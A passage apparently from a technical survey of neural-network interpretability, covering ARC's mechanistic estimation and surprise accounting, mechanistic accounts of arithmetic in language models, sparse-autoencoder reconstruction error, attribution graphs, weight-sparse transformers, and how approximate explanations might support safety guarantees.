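But whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. Every prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar reasoning about divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers the chance again. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250. The true number of pairs is 8,169. Nobody has proved that the corrected formula stays accurate for larger numbers, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

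The same default fails completely for pairs of primes that differ by 1. Here too it predicts thousands of pairs below one million, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, such as finding slightly more pairs than expected in some range. The other is that an overlooked relation may overturn the whole estimate, and the probabilities in the calculation don't cover this.

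Christiano and colleagues contrast a proof verifier with what they call a heuristic estimator. A verifier establishes nothing about a statement until someone supplies a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. They list six properties a good estimator should have, for example that its estimate of a sum equals the sum of its estimates of the terms. They knew of no estimator with all six.

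### Through one ReLU layer

Applied to a network, this means tracking how the inputs' statistics change from layer to layer. Take two neurons that feed into a third:

u = ReLU(z₁)
v = ReLU(z₂)
y = ReLU(u − v)

Suppose z₁ and z₂ each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.6. We want the average of y.

The simplest method tracks each neuron's mean and variance and treats the neurons as independent:

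1. The ReLU of a standard normal variable has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. These are the values for both u and v.
2. If u and v are independent, u − v has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826.
3. If u − v is also normal, the mean of y is 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329.

The true value is 0.178, so this estimate is nearly twice as high as it should be. Covariance propagation improves it by also tracking how pairs of neurons vary together. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the covariance after the ReLU is

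Cov(u, v) = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

With ρ = 0.6, the terms are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001, which sum to 0.180. The variance of u − v falls to 0.682 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322, which gives an estimate of 0.227 for the mean of y.

The remaining error comes from treating u − v as normal. Both neurons are off about 35% of the time, and u − v is then exactly zero, which almost never happens with a normal variable. Such departures from normality can be described by cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means (first order) and the variances and covariances (second order). Cumulants of third and higher order involve three or more factors at a time and are all zero for a normal distribution.

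Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced, extends the method to these higher orders:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, each variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each matrix multiplication, combine the cumulants using the weights. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial that approximates it well, and work out the new cumulants up to some maximum order K.
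4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated mean.

The method never runs the network on an input. A higher K gives a more accurate estimate in wide random networks but takes more computation, because a layer with 256 neurons has 65,536 ordered pairs of neurons and 16.8 million ordered triples.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic?

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but illustrates the idea with a function that reads n bits. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that the function's average output is 0. An estimator then runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC holds that a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs give information about those 100 inputs and nothing about the others. For n = 10 that is about 0.1, and for n = 100 it is practically zero.

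If the function always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is very inaccurate. ARC answers that such a regular function must have a short explanation, and that the estimator may return 1 only after it receives that explanation. Sampling shows that there is probably some reason for the 1s, but not what the reason is.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) turns this into a working rule that an estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, to single neurons and to anything calculated from them. For example, a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples doesn't justify assuming that they are correlated in general. An estimator may still check randomly chosen inputs, provided that it doesn't treat them as representative.

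### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is a demanding standard. If an estimate averages N runs of a network, its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, however complicated the network is. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every set of weights an explanation of about the same length as the weights or shorter, such that for any ε:

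time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator is allowed about as much computation as 10,000 runs and an error of at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. Sampling 10,000 inputs achieves this error on average.

ARC calls this the matching sampling principle, but the version above has a flaw, because the explanation could state the true average and the estimator could repeat it. ARC fixes this by giving the network a second input, c. The estimator now has to find the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and is judged by its average error over all c. Whoever writes the explanation doesn't know which c will be chosen. If c has 100 bits, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, far too many for the explanation to list the average for each one, so the explanation has to contain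 something that helps across values of c.

The estimator doesn't have to be accurate for every c, because in some architectures c could encode any computer program, and we couldn't expect an explanation of the network to cover the structure of every program.

ARC's reason for believing the principle is that a large deviation from a naive estimate needs a cause. Suppose that a function of 100 bits should return 1 half the time according to a simple analysis, but in fact does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 inputs. A mechanistic estimator could find it in one of two ways, depending on its cause:

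- Parts of the function may share inputs. If a function computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives an average of 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. The explanation can point this out, and the estimator then needs no test inputs.
- Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the function happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then says which bits matter, and the estimator checks all 1,024 combinations. This takes about a tenth of the computation that sampling would need, and the result is exact.

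ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents the broader conjecture behind this. It considers a property that a random circuit would be extremely unlikely to have, and conjectures that any circuit with the property has a special structure with a reasonably short description.

The principle is only that a good explanation exists, and finding one could still be impossibly hard. ARC therefore has a second version, in which another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. This version matters in practice, and it is a much stronger claim.

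ARC has matched sampling on several random problems without needing an explanation. One is to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of every plane in a random set, which is also the chance that a random ReLU layer outputs only zeros. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that also cover random logic formulas and the permanent of a random matrix.

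### Beating sampling on random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) applies cumulant propagation to MLPs whose weights are independent random draws. The estimator uses the weights of one network to predict that network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The researchers then average the squared error over many random networks.

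If each layer has n neurons and the target for the squared error is ε², the times are proportional to

sampling: n²/ε²

best estimator: n/ε²

Ignoring constant factors, the estimator is therefore faster by a factor of the width, which is 256 for the main networks in the experiments. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a fairly strict error target. Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU, which they used in most of their experiments.

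The result depended on treating each neuron's relation to itself separately. In a random network of width 256, two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/16. The first term in the covariance formula above is then 0.016 and the second is 0.0003, so dropping the later terms adds little error. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so in that case the later terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues calculate these self-correlation cases more exactly and, for some values of K, keep one extra summary number. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as width increased.

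With two hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the estimator beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, though in some cases the estimator reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Sampling methods that spread their inputs more evenly beat ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The researchers checked the errors by running each network on about 17 billion inputs.

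The estimators work less well on deep networks. With eight hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers of width n, the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If so, doubling the depth at K = 3 would raise this bound eightfold unless the width also doubled.

The method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695 will probably never occur, and the sampled estimate will be zero. For events 100 times rarer, around 1 in 570,000, the estimator's relative error was still below 30%. It beat every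 other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

These rare events lie in the tails of a nearly normal distribution. In a trained network, a rare output might come from a specific mechanism that low-order cumulants miss, so the result may not apply there.

Counting arithmetic operations also makes the method look faster than it is. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, and attributes this to a lack of optimisation for the hardware. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates as a training signal to teach a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked but took slightly more computation than ordinary training.

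ARC has since opened a contest to improve the estimates. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants predict the average outputs of random networks with eight hidden layers of width 256, and the later rounds offer at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

### How much coincidence is left?

Besides accuracy, ARC judges estimates by surprise accounting, which measures how much of a network's success still looks like a coincidence once the explanation is known. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about a coin toss counts as one bit.

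total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts everything in the explanation that had to turn out a certain way, and the second counts what the explanation still leaves to chance. The two parts correspond roughly to the length and tightness of a proof, but they have the same unit, so they can be added.

ARC demonstrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that reads eight bits and always outputs "true". The total for each explanation is its length in bits plus the bits of uncertainty it leaves about the outputs. With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes one bit and lowers the total to about 107. In fact, the two halves of the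 circuit always compute opposite values, so one of them is always true. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no uncertainty, so the total falls to 23.

For M₂,₂, the ten-parameter network that finds the second-largest of two numbers, ARC counts the checks in its explanation as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four step-to-step weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
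| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions where one neuron is active | 4 |
| Whether the two coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2,048 in each of the two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The last check uses the most bits, 11 per wedge, because two unrelated numbers would agree that closely only about once in 2¹¹ cases. The network's accuracy follows almost exactly from these facts, so almost no surprise remains.

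ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Nobody can measure that selection exactly. For M₂,₂, ARC judges 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the wedges nearly equal. The standard therefore involves some judgement, but it clearly rules out some explanations, such as checking the linear regions of a deep network one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

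### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network, M₄,₃, has four neurons and 32 parameters. It finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for M₂,₂. The researchers also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

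M₁₆,₁₀ does the same task for ten numbers, with 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that two of its neurons, which we can call a and b, keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately as follows:

new a = ReLU(a + b)
new b = ReLU(x − a − b)

Suppose both start at zero and the numbers are 1, 3 and 2. After the 1, a is 0 and b is 1. After the 3, a is 1 and b is 2. After the 2, a is 3 and b is 0. At each step, a + b is the largest number so far, and b is how much the latest number raised that maximum.

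Three more neurons build on these two. One calculates the largest number so far minus the latest number, and the other two do the same with one earlier position left out. Leaving out a position helps find the second-largest number. If the numbers are 1, 3 and 2, the maximum is still 3 when the first or last is left out, but it drops to 2, the second-largest, when the middle one is left out. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten maximums, each with a different position left out, and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16.

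The explanation covers only these five neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons with those in the handmade network. The formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complex ones. ARC did not bound these errors or estimate their effect, so its partial understanding doesn't yet yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

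ARC has set an open challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of M₁₆,₁₀ as well as sampling does for the same amount of computation. The method should be tested on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, to make sure it doesn't succeed by luck. Sampling is hard to beat here because the network takes so little computation to run. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling would be a major breakthrough.

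### Why training makes estimation harder

Low-order cumulants work well for random weights because the weights haven't been selected to produce complicated relations between neurons. Training can select for such relations. Suppose a and b are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and c = a × b. Each pair of the three is independent, so a method that tracks only pairs finds no relation and estimates the average of a × b × c as 0, but the true average is 1. A network with hundreds of neurons has millions of triples and far more groups of four or more, so the method needs a way to pick out the ones that matter.

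ARC proposes recording this information during training and supplying it as the explanation. By late 2025 it had partly solved one case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The explanation in this case is a set of tables of coefficients that describe the function as a polynomial. ARC believes an algorithm could build these tables alongside training, but had not found an efficient way to calculate the average output from them in general.

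*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) estimated how often small language models would produce particular rare outputs. The more mechanistic methods, which modelled the distribution of activations, did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. Importance sampling runs the model on a sample containing more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling.

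By early December 2026, ARC had published no general method that matches sampling on trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June, says that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" that involves finding and using structure, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

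In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation for a trained network isn't much harder than training the network. No one can yet predict a current large model's behavior from its weights. To find out how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, for example, someone has to run it and count.

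### What replaces the guarantee?

A careful estimate can be wrong by an enormous factor. Wu gives the example of counting completed Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. A better estimate starts with the grids whose boxes are all correct and treats only the rows and columns as independent. It gives 15,218. The true number is about 6.7 × 10²¹.

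The second estimate misses the relation between rows that pass through the same three boxes. Those boxes contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows are correct, the third must be too. If we count the possibilities for each set of three rows exactly, do the same for columns, and assume only that the rows as a whole are independent of the columns as a whole, we get 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.2% of the truth. Overlooking this relation caused nearly all of an error of 17 orders of magnitude, and nothing in the earlier calculation showed that it was missing.

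More valid arguments don't always improve an estimate either. Christiano and colleagues consider three unknown numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. The default estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that the first is 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof made the estimate worse. Someone who chose which true facts to reveal could deliberately make the estimate worse, but a badly chosen argument in a compact proof can only weaken the bound.

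ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check its explanation, so a mechanistic estimator, unlike a verifier program, may return a false answer when its explanation is false. ARC replies that the guarantee can come from how the explanation was made. If an algorithm builds explanations during training, and its estimates are provably accurate on average over the randomness of training, users can rely on that average without checking each explanation.

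ARC adds that some true explanations can't be checked quickly. Suppose training tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm with access to the search could record this, but the finished weights may contain no short evidence of it. ARC suggests that the estimator would need extra time proportional to the number of parameters to make up for the missing evidence. For M₁₆,₁₀ that would mean 432 times as much computation, and for a model with a trillion parameters it would be infeasible.

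This reply requires us to trust the algorithm that produced the explanation instead of the explanation itself, and no such algorithm exists yet for fully trained networks. The guarantee would also be an average over training runs, so it could fail for a particular network. Anyone who receives only the finished weights, without a record of how they were trained, could not use the guarantee.

Another objection is that some facts have no explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC until January of that year, gives the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text, which a language model simply has to learn. But if an explanation can include some facts without giving a reason for them, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked", which is what it is supposed to explain. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate these two kinds of fact, or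 to decide how much of an explanation's limited space to give each fact.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano wrote that ARC's view had changed and that it now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent. Its explanations can include facts without a reason only if they are about the outside world, like the one about "Obama", and simpler facts are preferable. Details with no structure can be left out, because the estimator can work them out when it has more computing time. Christiano expects that ARC could quickly test this separation between computation and outside facts, but only after it can explain trained networks whose tasks involve no outside data.

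## How much of a language model's computation do explanations leave out?

For most of what a language model does, researchers don't know in advance which algorithm to look for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Arithmetic is a good task for measuring this gap because the answers are easy to check and the possible methods are familiar.

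### Three accounts of arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, its main example, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer, using only about 200 important neurons (1.5%) in each layer.

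Each of these neurons follows a rule of thumb. One fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others, for example, respond to even numbers. Each rule raises the right answer's logit a little, and together the rules usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

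Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In three models, they found that the activations for a number a between 0 and 99 lie close to a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C places these nine values in the model's activations. The circle with T = 10 returns to the same point every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position, five MLP layers build the helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it.

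*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces a single sum, 36 + 59, through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some paths estimate the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Combining these gives 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

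The combination "6 and 9" needs features of its own because no neuron can detect a sum in one step. Suppose a neuron adds one term for each number and fires if the total is above zero. Together, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four terms as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it fires for both sums that equal 5, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6.

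### What the scores cover

Each study tested its account differently:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Set everything outside the circuit to its average | 96% faithfulness |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Removed all neurons for one type of rule | Accuracy on matching prompts fell by 29 points, from 95% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replaced the activation for a with the fitted helix | 86% of the real activation's effect on the correct logit |
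| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Kept 1% of GPT-J's neurons and set the rest to their averages | 80% of prompts still correct |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted formulas | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Reversed groups of features | Mostly the predicted effects, with no overall percentage |

The 96% is a faithfulness score, not an accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues divide the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, then rescale the result so that ablating everything scores 0. Suppose ablating everything gives a ratio of 0.5, and the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 24.5 and a wrong answer 25. The ratio is then 0.98 and the faithfulness is 96%, even though the circuit's answer is wrong. The score also depends on the choice of ablation, as do the circuit scores discussed earlier.

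Both Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark ran these tests only on prompts that the model answers correctly, so the scores don't cover its mistakes. Nikankin et al. looked at mistakes separately and found that wrongly answered prompts matched more rule neurons on average than correctly answered ones, but the neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less. So knowing which rules apply to a sum isn't enough to predict whether the model will get it right.

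The helix passes one important control test, in which a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The correctly ordered helix also works well for subtraction, but less well for some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it recovered 66% of the real activation's effect, while a generic compression to the same number of dimensions recovered 85%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not find this calculation, the central step, in the network.

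Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the answer their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. They regard the other two accounts as largely compatible with theirs, since neurons can implement rules of thumb using numbers represented on a helix. But some important features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, don't fit the trigonometric description.

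Other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that, when each number was a single token, the representation they learned depended on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account of longer sums in which noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary, so one digit of the answer is off by one. An explanation that left out the noise would not cover these mistakes.

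### The error left by sparse autoencoders

Many current tools describe activations in terms of features before looking for a circuit. A sparse autoencoder is like a crosscoder for a single layer, and its learned list of features is called a dictionary. The rest is the error term:

activation = sum of active features + reconstruction error

A circuit built from these features can hide the error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a common procedure that computes the error on the original prompt and holds it fixed while the features change. Before any feature changes, the outputs match the original model's exactly, however poor the dictionary is.

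Researchers usually report the error as the share of variance that the dictionary fails to explain. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this figure can be very misleading. Language models produce a few enormous activation values, which can put nearly all the variance in one direction. If 999 of 1,000 units of variance lie in that direction, a dictionary that reproduces them perfectly but misses a third of the last unit still explains 99.97%. If w is the share of variance in the dominant direction, and the dictionary reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

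unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33% with 64 features active at a time. These dictionaries were fairly small, with four features per dimension, so larger ones might do better. In Gemma Scope 2, a published set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

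Delisle and Tan reduced the error by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This lowered the remaining error by a third in Qwen, to about 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. It also made the most important features more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from another starting point. Without the change, an average of 3 of the top 50 features reappeared in GPT-2. With it, at least 73% of the top 50 reappeared in every affected model, although the share of all features that reappeared stayed between 44% and 68%.

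A small part of an activation can decide a model's answer and a large part can be irrelevant, so unexplained variance doesn't measure unexplained behaviour. The unexplained part, or error, has some structure. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could predict much of it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found the same kind of pattern in the first Gemma Scope autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error that was harder to predict linearly, which suggests that the general-purpose autoencoders had missed features they could have represented.

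A larger dictionary may still not capture everything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the pressure to use few features suppresses variation spread over many dimensions, even when the dictionary could represent it perfectly. So some of the error may come from this preference for short descriptions. Linearly predictable error has structure in the sense used earlier, but predicting it doesn't reveal what it does.

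### Replacement models and error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues go further and replace whole MLP layers with features. Their cross-layer transcoder is an auxiliary network that predicts each MLP layer's output from features active at that layer and earlier ones. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention layers.

With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. Running on its own, it chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a replacement with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. These figures are from March 2025.

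To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever each MLP reconstruction in the replacement model missed, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. They draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the prompt's tokens and the features affect each other and the output. Each correction to an MLP reconstruction appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes influence later nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

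Two scores summarise how much an explanation leaves out. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from sources other than error nodes, and the replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces all the way back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because the losses compound at each step. If every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources, only 64% of the influence is still traceable after two steps.

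Most graphs are also too large to read without pruning. In another example, the default pruning reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

The corrected model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but the two diverged when researchers altered a feature. One layer later, the effects of the change were similar in both models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers.

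Some graphs leave out the most interesting part of the computation. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on the model's attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed.

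### Training models to be easier to explain

Developers can also shrink the gap by changing the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

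One circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects quotation marks, another records which kind they are, and an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its kind. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation leaves out most of their connections.

Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than a high score on familiar prompts.

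Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, more sparsity makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

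A small circuit for one task doesn't explain what its weights do on other inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights on text like the training data. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

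| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of that model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

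### Circuits made of neurons

Reconstruction error disappears if the explanation uses the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses neurons to explain subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and the circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features.

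This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoder features gave much better results than neurons. But they selected neurons by how active they were, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the answer, so the earlier comparison may have underestimated neurons.

Using neurons still leaves some of the computation unexplained, but in different places. The faithfulness test sets all other MLP neurons to their averages, so it doesn't show what they do on a particular prompt, and someone still has to explain the 200 neurons it keeps. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Five of the groups changed the model's top answer when altered. When Arora and colleagues also restricted the connections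 between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness on subject–verb agreement. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Which steps of a proof are missing?

None of these studies proves a bound on a language model's behaviour over all inputs. As described earlier, the crosscoder bound for a whole 33-million-parameter model was vacuous, and Somani's certificate covers only a fixed list of prompts in a simplified model.

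Two-digit addition doesn't need such a proof. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on all 10,000 sums and found that it got 80.5% right. An explanation becomes necessary when there are too many inputs to try, and most steps of the small-network proofs then have no adequate counterpart:

| Step in the small-network proofs | Nearest counterpart in a language model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the inputs and correct answers | A list of sums | A similar specification for ordinary text |
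| Build an idealised model that gives answers by itself | A replacement model | Close agreement with the original without corrections for each prompt, and an explanation of attention |
| Prove the idealised model's margin for many inputs at once | None in these studies | A shortcut like the symmetry of the permutation networks |
| Limit the error on every input | Average reconstruction error on sampled text | A maximum that also holds for untested text |
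| Carry that limit through all the layers | The layer-by-layer crosscoder procedure | A final limit smaller than the margin |

The average error on a sample of text is a particularly poor substitute for an upper bound on the error. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data often have a larger reconstruction error, so an average over familiar text may underestimate the error on unfamiliar prompts.

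## Can an approximate explanation support a safety guarantee?

Nobody can yet prove a bound on how far a language model departs from its explanation across all possible inputs. But a safety guarantee can make a weaker claim, such as a bound on the share of inputs on which a system fails or an estimate of the probability of failure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allow all of these, but they accept an estimate only if more computation is certain to bring it closer to the truth.

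For the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the claims would be:

| Claim about | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | The network is right on all 16,777,216 sequences | False for a typical network |
| A share of inputs | The network is right on at least 95.3% of sequences | The inputs people actually use may come from the other 4.7% |
| An estimated probability | The network is right on about 99.9% of random sequences | The estimate may be wrong, and the inputs may not be random |

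Dalrymple and colleagues also grade verification methods from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing gets a 1. A method gets a 9 if it proves a limit on the probability of failure, and a 10 if people can also read and check the proof. They regard 8 and above as strong guarantees. Compact proofs would get a 9 on this scale, but the grade depends only on the kind of guarantee, so a proof that accuracy is at least 0% would also get a 9.

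### The sequences a proof leaves out

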